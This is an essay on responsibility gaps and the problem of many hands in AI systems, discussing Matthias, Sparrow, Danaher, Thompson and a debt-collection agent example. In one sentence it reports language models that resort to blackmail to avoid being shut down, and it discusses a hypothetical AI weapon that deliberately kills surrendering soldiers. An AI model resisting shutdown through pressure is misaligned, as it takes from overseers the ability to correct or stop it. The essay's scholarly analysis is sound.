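# Responsibility gaps and the problem of many hands in distributed AI systems

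## What responsibility requires, and what it means for it to be missing

A responsibility gap occurs when a harm seems to call for holding someone responsible, but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term for harms involving learning systems, whose behaviour comes from training or experience rather than from rules written by a programmer. He claimed that nobody has enough control over what such a system does to be responsible for it. Political theorists had by then spent more than two decades on a related problem, the problem of many hands, in which people can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome but not any individual member. The two problems now arise together because companies have begun to use AI agents (AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or other systems) that pass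 work to other companies' agents.

Suppose a letting company uses an AI agent to manage its rent accounts. The agent finds forty accounts in arrears and passes them to a debt-collection firm's agent to recover the money. That agent matches one of the forty names to a woman who has never rented from the company and reports her to a credit bureau. Her bank withdraws its mortgage offer. No employee at either company has looked at her name, and two other companies built the agents.

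Causal responsibility requires only a contribution to the outcome, so both agents, the employees who set them running, and the engineers who built them all have it. Culpability means being rightly open to blame for a harm, and a person can cause a harm without being culpable. Whoever owes the woman an account of why this happened to her is answerable, meaning that others may rightly ask them to explain and justify their part, whether or not they did anything wrong. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm, such as the cost of the lost mortgage, or to bear a penalty for it. Someone also has to withdraw the false report and stop the agent from making another. This is forward-looking responsibility, a duty to prevent harm or put it right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* similarly distinguishes a lawyer's responsibility to her client, which is a duty, from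 her moral responsibility for something she has done, and both from merely having caused it.

Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should hand tasks to one another, would have liability follow the chain of contracts. If A delegates to B and B to C, and C fails, A recovers its loss from B, and B from C. That would settle accounts between the letting company and the collection firm. But the woman has no contract with either, and knowing which company pays does not show whether anyone there did wrong. Tomašev and colleagues also concede that expecting a human user to audit an agent many steps down the chain may be neither feasible nor reasonable, so long chains risk an "accountability vacuum". They propose a "liability firebreak", a point at which an agent must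 either take on full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the human for new authority.

### Blame, control and knowledge

Most of the dispute over responsibility gaps is about blame, which Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, explained through ordinary feelings. If someone accidentally treads on my hand while trying to help me, he observed, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I would not feel the same resentment. He called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings "reactive attitudes", which respond to the goodwill, or lack of it, in how other people treat us. On this view, to hold someone responsible is to be rightly disposed to resent them for an injury, or to thank or praise them for a kindness. Matthias adopts this as one of two meanings of responsibility. The other is that a person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs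 when asked.

Strawson also distinguished two kinds of plea that people make to deflect resentment. "He didn't know" and "He couldn't help it" leave the person a full member of the moral community and deny only that this injury showed ill will or disregard. "He's only a child" asks us to suspend resentment towards that person altogether. The people in a responsibility gap rely on the first kind. The staff of the letting company, the collection firm and the two developers are competent adults whom others can blame for plenty of things, but each of them might truthfully say "I didn't know" or "I couldn't help it" about the woman's lost mortgage.

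The two pleas correspond to two conditions for moral responsibility. The control condition requires that the person had suitable control over what happened, and the knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, the relevant facts and risks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually regard each condition as necessary for praise or blame and the two together as sufficient.

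What someone should have known depends on when they acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts the case of a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, when worms were nearly unknown. It spread much faster than he had expected. Whether he was negligent is debatable, because people had so little experience with such programs. A programmer who offered the same excuse today would get no sympathy. By the same reasoning, the first firm whose collection agent confuses two people with similar names may have an excuse that the tenth firm lacks.

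"Suitable" control is harder to define. Matthias borrows the phrase from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a responsible person must have control over her behaviour and its consequences "in a suitable sense". He takes this to mean that she knows the particular facts surrounding her action, can freely form a decision, and can select one of a suitable set of available alternatives. Fischer and Ravizza require less, since their notion of "guidance control" does not include the ability to do otherwise. As *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* summarises it, the process that actually leads to the action need only respond in some suitable way to the person's reasons for acting. That article argues that this requirement is too weak. Fischer and Ravizza also treat knowledge as separate from control, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes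 to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* describes as the orthodox position. Matthias, like a minority of later writers, treats knowledge as part of control.

This distinction affects who has an excuse. The manager who bought the collection agent had control over the purchase, since she decided freely and for reasons, and could have decided otherwise. But she could not foresee or control the particular match that led to a stranger losing her mortgage. If blame for the match requires knowing the facts surrounding it, she has an excuse. Her excuse is much weaker if blame requires only that she controlled the decision to buy and knew, or should have known, that such agents misidentify people.

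### Four gaps, and why closing one can leave another open

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people who speak of "the" responsibility gap conflate at least four problems with different causes.

The culpability gap, which is the one that concerned Matthias, occurs when people do wrong or cause harm but all of them have a legitimate excuse. For example, a road crash might involve a driver using a carmaker's automated system, which relies on digital systems from another company, machine learning from a third and data from other drivers. Agencies also set standards, regulate traffic and issue licences. The crash was avoidable, yet no individual in this network could have predicted or prevented it.

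A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another. For example, a doctor who relies on a learning system for a diagnosis cannot tell her patient how the system separates positive cases from negative ones, and to a large extent neither can its designers. Even if the diagnosis is correct and the doctor is blameless, the patient does not get an answer to a reasonable question.

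Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain themselves to a forum that can question them, pass judgement and impose consequences. When a government department adopts an AI system, discretion moves from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies whose work the public cannot inspect. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of American welfare systems, in which private contractors could not or would not explain their systems' mistakes.

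Their remaining category, the active responsibility gap, is forward-looking and covers people who do not recognize a duty or cannot fulfill it. The manager of a technology company may sincerely believe that her products benefit the public and that limiting their harms is not her job. A soldier with an AI-based weapon may know that international law constrains its use, but lack the training to comply or the strength to resist superiors who want it used another way.

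This classification has no separate entry for liability, which it treats as the legal counterpart of culpability. The omission matters because legal reforms can secure payment without settling anything else. If a no-fault fund compensates the woman who lost her mortgage, that payment does not change the agent or establish whether anyone did wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that a rich company may absorb such payments, and that a liability regime does not cover careless conduct that has not yet caused a provable harm.

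Explanation has limits too. If engineers reconstructed exactly how the collection firm's agent picked the wrong person, they would largely answer her question. But blame depends on what people knew or should have known beforehand, and a reconstruction that takes specialists months after the event shows little about that. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024), a survey of the philosophical debate, makes the same point about public bodies, where rules that require explainable AI may improve public accountability without reducing the culpability gap.

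Blame does not always require an explanation either. A commander who knows that a weapon behaves unpredictably, and sends it on a mission anyway, is open to blame for the civilians it unlawfully kills, even if nobody can explain why it fired on them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also apply this to car company managers and road safety regulators and, more hesitantly, to engineers, who have less say in such decisions. In these cases, making people aware of their duties in advance removes their excuse afterwards.

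Da Silva doubts that the four belong together. He defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that seems due for a harm and the responsibility that accounts of moral responsibility allow us to assign. Failures of public explanation and of professional awareness are real problems, but they have different causes and remedies, and solving them could leave the mismatch in place. He seems right about the terminology. An engineer who never thought about her duties is hardly an example of nobody being responsible, since she may be to blame for exactly that failure to think. The fourfold list is still worth keeping as a check on proposed remedies, because advocates who use it have to say which kind of responsibility they would restore.

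### A true gap or an evidence problem

Some harms that nobody is responsible for are not responsibility gaps. When a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution, the owner may want someone to blame, but Da Silva notes that all sides agree it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to bear moral responsibility. Under conditions he reports from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, a gap exists when something with only minimal agency does a thing, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been. A storm doesn't meet these conditions because it has no agency. The collection agent arguably has minimal agency, and a human clerk who reported the wrong woman to a credit bureau without checking would have been to blame.

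Gaps also come in degrees. In 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify any individual whose fault was serious enough to justify a penalty in proportion to the disaster. Da Silva counts such cases as possible gaps because, although some individuals are responsible, their shares of the responsibility seem too small in proportion to the deaths.

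A responsibility gap is easily confused with a much more ordinary problem, a lack of evidence. In a true gap nobody is responsible, whereas in an evidence problem somebody is, but investigators cannot identify them. One way to separate the two is to imagine a complete record of who did what, what each person knew and what each could have changed. If someone in that record met the control and knowledge conditions, the problem was one of evidence. For example, a supervisor at the collection firm might have received several complaints about mistaken identity and left the agent running. But if everyone at all four companies had tested with reasonable care, and the error came from an interaction between the two agents that none of them could have anticipated, then nobody met those conditions and the gap was real.

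The Therac-25 case shows how easily responsibility can seem absent when it is only hard to assign. In the 1980s, this computer-controlled radiation machine massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three of them. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the engineers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any single person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not conclude that moral responsibility was absent, since many of those involved could have acted differently. But the number of causes made it harder to identify the right person to answer for the harm and make amends.

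Both possibilities can arise from the same kind of AI agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an owner who hides control of an agent behind anonymous shell companies, and an owner who dies while the agent continues to operate. Investigators with enough legal power could identify the hidden owner, so that case is a problem of evidence. The owner's death may leave a true gap if she set the agent up carefully and circumstances later changed. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers "in ways that resist clean attribution". This could describe a problem of evidence or a true gap, and the paper leaves the question of fault open.

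*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) makes the bolder claim that large deployments produce true gaps even when everything works as designed. Once agents generate decisions faster than people can check them, staff keep approving them through formally correct procedures, but no one both authorises and understands them. This mechanism is plausible, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that responsibility becomes "structurally undefined". A reviewer who has seconds for each decision may well have an excuse for any particular mistake, but somebody set that pace and may have known that reviewers could not keep up. The responses the paper lists include slowing the flow of decisions, which implies that an organisation has control over it.

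The remedies differ accordingly. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified audits of harms in multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents, possibly from different companies, pass work to one another. It adopts the fourfold classification and aims at the culpability and public accountability gaps. Auditors would work out from recorded conduct which actions caused the harm. Tomašev and colleagues likewise want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom. Such records could identify the supervisor who ignored the complaints, but they cannot make up for control or foresight that people lacked at the time.

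Whichever kind of responsibility is at stake, asking whether anyone is responsible for a failure once the evidence is in differs from asking whether the failure gets corrected. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect the answers to go together to some extent, because people who can regularly and legitimately escape blame have less reason to prevent harm. But a company can repair a faulty agent within the hour without anyone settling who was at fault, and a court can take years to settle fault while the same error goes on harming people. The claim that legal and organisational institutions can catch and correct AI failures before the harm multiplies depends on both answers and on how long each takes.

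## The view that learning machines leave no one responsible

Matthias begins with ordinary machines, for which people already know how to assign responsibility. The operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The operating manual transfers responsibility from the manufacturer to the operator, because she can learn from it exactly how the machine will respond to each thing she does, and so can control it. The manual doesn't have to be written down if everyone already knows how the thing behaves, as with a candle. Someone who burns down his own house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

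He argues that learning machines break this arrangement. The argument has six premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the manufacturer to the operator, so one of them normally has it.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so the manufacturer can no longer predict what it will do in a given situation.
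4. The operator cannot steer it either, because the machine selects its own actions and no manual specifies them in advance.
5. Human supervision is often impossible, because the machine has information that the operator lacks or works too fast for her to follow.
6. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same tasks.
7. Therefore learning machines will cause some harms for which nobody is responsible.

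Matthias's example for the premise about supervision is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images. Its designers meant it for rural areas with no senior pathologist, so requiring a pathologist to check every result would defeat its purpose. The premise about society explains why he thinks the gap will keep growing, since people could otherwise close it by going back to simpler machines, but it does not help show that nobody is responsible for a given harm. It is also less secure than the other premises, because although planetary exploration may well need machines that learn, an office block could manage with a fixed lift program and slightly longer waits.

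### The lift and the Mars vehicle

In one of Matthias's cases, a control system for the lifts in an office tower learns the building's traffic by trial and error to keep waiting times short. If a conference takes over the thirty-fourth floor for a week, the system should learn to leave idle lifts there, and unlearn this when the conference ends. One day it leaves an important executive waiting on that floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer can reply that the system had altered its own parameters since installation, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or averted this wait. The manufacturer may even have a mathematical proof that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run. But the system learns only by making mistakes, so its designer has to permit them. Matthias concludes that such errors are a feature of the system and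 not merely a flaw in the product.

An unpredictable wait can still be the manufacturer's fault. A manufacturer can prevent half-hour waits without predicting any of them. For example, it could add a fixed rule that sends the nearest lift to anyone who has waited five minutes, regardless of what the learning part of the system would otherwise do. If the manufacturer could easily have added such a rule but didn't, it had control over this kind of outcome, though not over the particular one.

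In Matthias's first version of the Mars example, the vehicle does not learn. A technician steers it from Earth with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. A sandstorm hides the ground and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss collectively, as it does for other accidents without fault. In the second version, the vehicle steers itself and learns. After each stretch of ground, it stores a video image and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. It also falls into a hole, but the operator gave no command that led it there. The programmer can say that the method was appropriate and correctly coded, and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered after landing.

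Nobody is responsible in either version, though for different reasons, so a machine does not have to learn to leave no one responsible. The technician lost control because of dust and distance, whereas the programmer handed the decision over on purpose, so it is fair to question his choices. His defence rests on the assumption that ground of similar difficulty looks similar on video. If dust can make a hole look like flat ground, that assumption was wrong before launch, and a trial in a desert on Earth might have exposed the error. If no trial could have exposed it, the loss is the same kind of accident as the one in the sandstorm.

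In a note to the lift case, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts of this type if the manual did not properly advertise their dangers. He calls this a different point, which it is, since the blame would be for the sale rather than the wait, and he adds that there might have been no safe alternative to sell. But the concession limits his conclusion to harms that followed a proper warning. It also creates a difficulty for his account of the manual. An operator who puts an ordinary machine to use signals that she accepts responsibility for it. If the manual says that the lift will occasionally strand people for half an hour, and the building's owner reads this and installs it anyway, it is hard to see why she does not accept responsibility for the stranding. Matthias could answer that a warning gives her no control over when it happens, but she still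 controls whether it can happen at all, since she could have bought another lift.

### Whether knowing the error rate is enough

On the knowledge condition, Matthias also concedes that a manufacturer can predict a learning machine's behavior statistically. It may know, for instance, that 97% of its lifts operate within 1% of their optimal performance. But he argues that this is "not a guarantee against errors of the machine" and so does not help to settle who is responsible.

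People are often responsible for harms they did not know would occur. A drunk driver does not know which pedestrian he will hit, or that he will hit anyone. The firm with the debt-collection agent may know more than he does. Suppose tests show that the agent picks the wrong person once in every 500 matches, and the firm runs 10,000 matches a month. It should expect about twenty false matches a month. If the errors are independent, the probability of a month without any is 0.998 to the power of 10,000, or about two in a billion. The manager can be almost certain that someone will be wrongly matched, even though she does not know who. If not knowing who excused her, it would also excuse a shop that sold a thousand toasters knowing that two of them would catch fire.

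Some recent legal work takes the same view. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that liability does not require anyone to have intended a specific output. It is enough that people made deliberate decisions that created a foreseeable risk of that kind of output, and chose to run the system anyway. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that courts in product liability cases routinely use manufacturers' internal risk assessments as evidence of which hazards they knew or could have known about. A developer's own test results could be used in the same way. A developer that declined to test might still be liable, since a 1973 ruling quoted in the paper holds manufacturers to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". *Ethical risk for AI* (2025) similarly claims that whoever makes the decisions about an AI system is ethically responsible for the risks those decisions impose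 on others, and uses robotaxis as one example.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) reports a proposal by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. Whether this conflicts with the view that foreseeing a category is enough depends on how one describes the error. People can know that some errors will occur without knowing that the agent will report this woman on this day. A reasonable test of whether foresight is specific enough is whether it helps someone choose a precaution. A firm that knows its agent confuses people with similar names can require a matching date of birth before it reports anyone. The figure of 97% for the lifts is much less useful, because the manufacturer cannot tell from it whether the remaining lifts are a few seconds slow or leave people stranded.

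Matthias also imagines a harder case, in which an advanced version of Sony's robot dog, AIBO, discovers that galloping saves battery power, then runs into a small child and injures him. Tests of the dog's original walk would not have shown how often this would happen. But its makers knew that it could change how it moved, in a home where children might be playing. It is debatable whether that is enough to make a speed limit an obvious precaution.

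Knowing a system's exact error rate does not by itself make anyone blameworthy. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) discuss a company that sells a malaria drug knowing that it makes some patients hallucinate. They suppose that the acceptable rate is at most one patient in a thousand. If the drug meets that standard, the company is responsible for the hallucinations and may owe compensation, but it is not to blame for them. They call the degree of reliability that a system morally ought to have its "tolerance level", and argue that nobody is to blame for the failures of a system that meets it. Matthias says something similar about the cancer program, whose designers deliberately made it more likely to raise false alarms than to miss a tumour. He argues that society as a whole decides to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks.

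So a person who decides to sell or use a machine can meet the knowledge condition through statistical foresight, provided that it covers the relevant kind of harm. Whether they are to blame then depends on whether the risk was a reasonable one to impose. Nobody is to blame for harms that follow from reasonable risks. On the conditions that Da Silva reports from Himmelreich, some of these harms would still count as responsibility gaps, because a human who made the same mistake through carelessness would have been to blame. But they are far fewer than the harms that nobody could specifically predict.

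### Models that stop learning before release

Matthias most emphasized machines that keep learning while in use, but many current systems do not. Developers usually train a large language model, test it, and release it with fixed parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The model behind the collection agent would not change as the agent worked through the list of debtors.

This removes one of the obstacles he described. He thought that nobody could fully check a system that learns by trial and error, even indirectly, because the information stored in it always changes. The developer of a fixed model can test the version its customers will use. An error that one customer reports probably also affects others running that version, so the report can warn everyone who hears of it. On this point, his argument applies less well to many of today's models than to the lift in his example.

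Other parts of Matthias's argument fit these systems better. He observed that a neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so people can find out only by giving it inputs and watching what it does. This is still a serious limitation after training has finished, particularly for a system with a vast range of possible inputs. Unlike a lift, which responds to calls from a known number of floors, an AI agent may have to respond to any email, web page or message from another company's agent, and its developer can test only a tiny fraction of these. Some agents also keep notes from one task to the next, so their behaviour can change with use even though the underlying model stays the same. Matthias also noted that software agents act out of sight of their makers, who may not hear of a fault until much later, a description that fits an AI agent with access to a company's accounts rather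 well.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies this argument directly to AI agents. It argues that any one individual is hard to blame because users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control of what an agent does. But responsibility does not require complete control. We blame dog owners and drivers on icy roads when they take foolish risks, even though they lack such control. Several people may also be partly to blame even when it is hard to blame any one of them.

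*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* argues nearly the opposite. It holds that when a system develops unexpected behaviour in pursuit of a goal a human gave it, the human is more responsible for having specified that goal. The paper's example is language models that resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The argument goes too far for the first developer to encounter such behaviour, because her surprise does not mean she should have known more beforehand. It is more persuasive for developers who set similar goals after others have published the finding. They may not know when or how their own model will misbehave, but they know what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

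### Sparrow on weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar result by elimination. He imagines a pilotless aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. There is no targeting error or confusion in its orders. The AI had reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners or the wish to frighten other soldiers, but none that could justify the attack. A human who did this would be charged with war crimes, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when an AI does it.

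The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. Whoever then sends it into battle takes on the responsibility. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

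The next candidate for responsibility is the commanding officer. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for weapons that are merely unpredictable, including the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote. He rejects it for a weapon that really chose its own targets, because the officer's orders would influence what the weapon did without determining it, and it would be unfair to punish her for decisions she did not control.

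The only remaining candidate is the machine itself, which could be responsible for a crime only if we could punish it. Sparrow thinks that punishment requires suffering, so docking the machine's wages or damaging its parts would not be enough. It would have to suffer in such a way that, if we later found it innocent, we would feel we had seriously wronged it. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of a human soldier would achieve nothing, since we should be just as concerned about its death as about the soldier's.

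Sparrow draws a more restrictive conclusion than Matthias, who expects society to keep using learning machines and adapt its practices to them. Sparrow argues that using autonomous weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes. He says that armies that kill people without meeting this condition treat them like vermin, and that the families of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and why they died. Requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time, but he expects armies to drop that requirement because combat is getting too fast for human decisions and the radio link is an obvious target.

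Sparrow compares a machine to a child soldier to explain how it could be independent enough to excuse its commander but not developed enough to be responsible itself. Simpson and Müller make the most damaging reply, which turns this comparison against him. They agree that children can cause harm for which nobody is fully responsible. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. Simpson and Müller say that no one was fully morally responsible for his death, assuming that the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it. But nobody had armed the boys or sent them to kill, whereas Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, armed abducted children and led them into massacres. He is undoubtedly responsible for those deaths, and the children's partial independence does not excuse him. By the same reasoning, an army that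 entrusts lethal decisions to a machine not competent to make them is responsible for the results.

This answers Sparrow when the army knew, or should have known, that the machine was not competent. It does not settle the case of an army that had tested its weapon thoroughly and had good grounds to believe it would spare surrendering soldiers. Here Simpson and Müller accept that there may be killings for which nobody is to blame, but deny that this makes the weapon impermissible. They require that the weapon expose civilians to less risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and that this risk be as low as the technology allows. They compare the weapon to a dam built above a valley that floods. The dam creates a new danger, because it might collapse and drown the villagers, but they are better off with it if a collapse is less likely to kill them than the floods were.

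The disagreement is over whether the victims of a war are owed only a fair distribution of risk, or also a person who is responsible for each death. Sparrow could accept that fewer civilians would die and still object that nobody would be responsible for the remaining deaths. However, he admits that wars already include accidental deaths for which perhaps nobody could justly be held responsible, and he treats them as regrettable but inevitable. He objects to weapons whose killings would typically have no responsible person. If the machines were reliable enough to meet Simpson and Müller's conditions, such killings might be no more frequent than they are now, and it is hard to see why his argument would forbid the machines if it permits the accidents.

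*The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies that the commander chose whether to activate the weapon, so the control condition still holds and she is open to blame. But this shows only that she controlled the activation. An officer with excellent evidence that the weapon would behave lawfully also chose to activate it, and blaming both officers equally would ignore what each knew. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* makes a similar point about law. One could hold people responsible because they chose to act through a machine, but their legal responsibility for its failures is not absolute and depends on which risks they could foresee and what precautions they took.

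Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. This would give the families of the dead someone to hold to account. Accepting responsibility would not give that person control or foresight they lacked, so the proposal is better understood as a way to make someone answerable without fault than as proof that someone is to blame.

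### Danaher on the wish to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) moves the argument from war to everyday uses of robots and distinguishes punishment from compensation. He thinks gaps in compensation are fairly easy to fill, because legislators can make companies pay without proof of fault or set up insurance funds for victims. Gaps in punishment are harder to fill, because on the retributive view people should be punished only if they deserve it, and in proportion to their wrongdoing.

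Danaher's argument combines a claim about psychology with a claim about desert. The psychological claim is that people who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer to punish. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will want to punish the robots or their makers. But neither will deserve it, so the desire for retribution will go unsatisfied. Danaher calls this a retribution gap. To support the psychological claim, he cites evidence that every known human society punishes wrongdoers, and experiments in which people punish those who break group norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. He also cites studies by the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, who found that people base punishments on how serious and blameworthy an act was, even when they claim to care more about deterrence.

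Danaher argues that robots are unfitting targets for retributive punishment because they probably lack the intentions and moral understanding that culpability requires. He considers their makers unfitting too, because someone deserves such punishment only if she intended the harm or was reckless or grossly negligent about it. Large teams also build these machines, so any blame may be divided among many people, leaving each with a share that falls far short of the gravity of the harm. A retribution gap can therefore exist where there is no culpability gap. An engineer who was ordinarily negligent is open to blame, but on this standard she does not deserve the punishment that a bereaved family may want for her.

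Danaher considers holding senior managers responsible for their robots, as commanders are for their troops, but doubts that this would work. He cites the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed in 1946 for war crimes by his troops in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know what they were doing. A rule that strict ensures that there is someone to punish, but that person may not deserve it, while a milder rule may leave the gap open. Danaher adds that a strict rule could discourage useful robots, such as cars that have fewer accidents than human drivers, and would be hard to apply to loose networks of developers with no clear hierarchy.

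Danaher raises the best objection himself. Someone who believes in retribution wants people to get what they deserve, and in a retribution gap nobody who deserves punishment escapes it, so she has nothing to regret, any more than when a storm destroys a house. Danaher accepts this, but says the gap matters because people may punish scapegoats, or lose faith in the courts and take the law into their own hands. They might also become more willing to listen to opponents of retribution. His conclusion is therefore mainly a prediction about how people will react, which researchers can test.

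*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports a survey of participants in the United States, Japan and Germany, using a case based on Sparrow's. Danaher had guessed that people would mostly look to manufacturers and programmers for someone to blame. The participants showed considerable willingness to hold the machine itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who dealt with it. If people react this way to real harms, fewer people than Danaher feared may want retribution and have no target for it.

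This would not make their blame accurate. Danaher discusses earlier experiments in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. In another experiment, people held robots less responsible the less human the robots looked. Neither an explanation nor a human appearance makes a robot more or less deserving of blame, but manufacturers control both. He warns that a company could exploit this by designing robots that attract blame for its own failures. The survey concerned an imaginary war crime, so it is weak evidence about how people would respond to a car crash or a lost mortgage. But if its result applies to such cases, the people most likely to benefit are managers and developers who knew the error rate and could have lowered it but did not.

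## The view that the difficulty lies in many people acting together

Danaher's remark that blame for a robot may be divided among a large team points to an older explanation that doesn't depend on learning machines. Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the results. If AI failures are mostly cases of this problem, the remedies are likely to be familiar, such as clearer job descriptions, reporting lines and contracts.

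### Thompson's tests for officials' excuses

Thompson rejected the two usual answers. The hierarchical answer puts responsibility on whoever stands highest in the chain of authority. But a minister has imperfect control over thousands of subordinates. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) describes "taking full responsibility" as a familiar ritual, after which the leader typically suffers few consequences and the search for anyone else responsible often stops.

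The collective answer is that everyone connected with the decision is equally responsible, or that only the institution is. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of anonymous student notes on the 1980 paper, records the objection that we normally blame an official who protested against a bad policy less than one who went along with it. The collective answer doesn't allow for these different degrees of blame.

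Thompson proposed to hold an official responsible only if she meets two tests, one causal and one volitional. Something she did or failed to do must have been a cause of the outcome, and she must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Most of his work is about which excuses show that an official fails one of these tests.

Officials in a large organisation can often truthfully say "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because they are interchangeable. But if this excuses one of them, it excuses them all, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, therefore adjusts the causal test so that an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had nobody else done something sufficient to produce it. For example, if two managers each send the order to switch on an unsafe AI agent, and either order is enough, then neither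 is strictly necessary. But each would be necessary without the other, so both managers count as causes.

"It's not my job" can be a good excuse when the person's role really is far removed from the decision. An adviser may also say that somebody else made the final choice, but according to Wikisum, Thompson thinks whether this excuses her depends on how much influence she had.

Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. An oil executive need not have foreseen that a particular drilling team would skip a particular procedure if she should have known that such mistakes were probable, for instance because the company gave its crews strong incentives to finish quickly. The same standard applies to the manager of the debt-collection firm and her agent's error rate. Thompson applies it to human subordinates, whose behaviour nobody can predict in detail either, so the unpredictability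 of AI agents hardly gives managers a new excuse.

He also does not take "I had no choice" literally. He cites Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses between the two, even though he did not choose his alternatives. Government regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they had the authority to make the companies spend more on safety.

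Describing the outcome precisely also helps to identify who is responsible. In 2010 a drilling rig operated by BP exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. It may be impossible to name an individual who caused the environmental damage as a whole, but it is easier to find out who failed to take the usual precautions at the well.

Thompson thinks these tests find responsible individuals far more often than people expect, but he admits that even after we give everyone their share of blame, the harm is larger than all the shares put together. This is a gap in proportion, like the one Da Silva saw in the 1987 ferry disaster. But it probably doesn't arise because many people acted together. A driver who glances at his phone for two seconds may kill five people, and his fault also looks small beside the deaths, even though he acted alone.

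### Putting someone in charge of the design

Because of this remainder, Thompson turns from responsibility for a disaster to responsibility for the structure that allowed it. Officials who knew that an organisation's procedures were dangerous, and had the power to change them, are to blame if they did nothing. But procedures usually have many authors too. Some have left, some knew of the defect but lacked the power to fix it, and others had the power but did not know.

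Thompson's solution is to assign the duty of oversight in advance. Investigators first work out what went wrong, separating structural defects from individual errors. The organisation or the government then appoints particular people as overseers, who must monitor the structure and change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, everyone will know whom to blame, even if dozens of people contribute to the next disaster. Thompson notes the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by adding more people, though their duties are better defined.

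An overseer has to be independent and well informed, and these two requirements match the two parts of the volitional test. They conflict because someone who knows an organisation's bad habits has usually learned about them from friends inside it, and may be reluctant to act against those friends.

Thompson cites the commission that Congress set up after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 as an example of how not to investigate. It chose not to assign individual blame, and one of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have split the commission. Its final report therefore used phrases such as "information was not shared", which described failures without attributing them to anyone. A reader who wanted to prevent a repetition could not tell which office should have shared what with whom. Thompson's case for identifying individuals holds even for people who do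 not want to punish anyone, because they cannot redesign a job without knowing what the person in it did and what else she could realistically have done.

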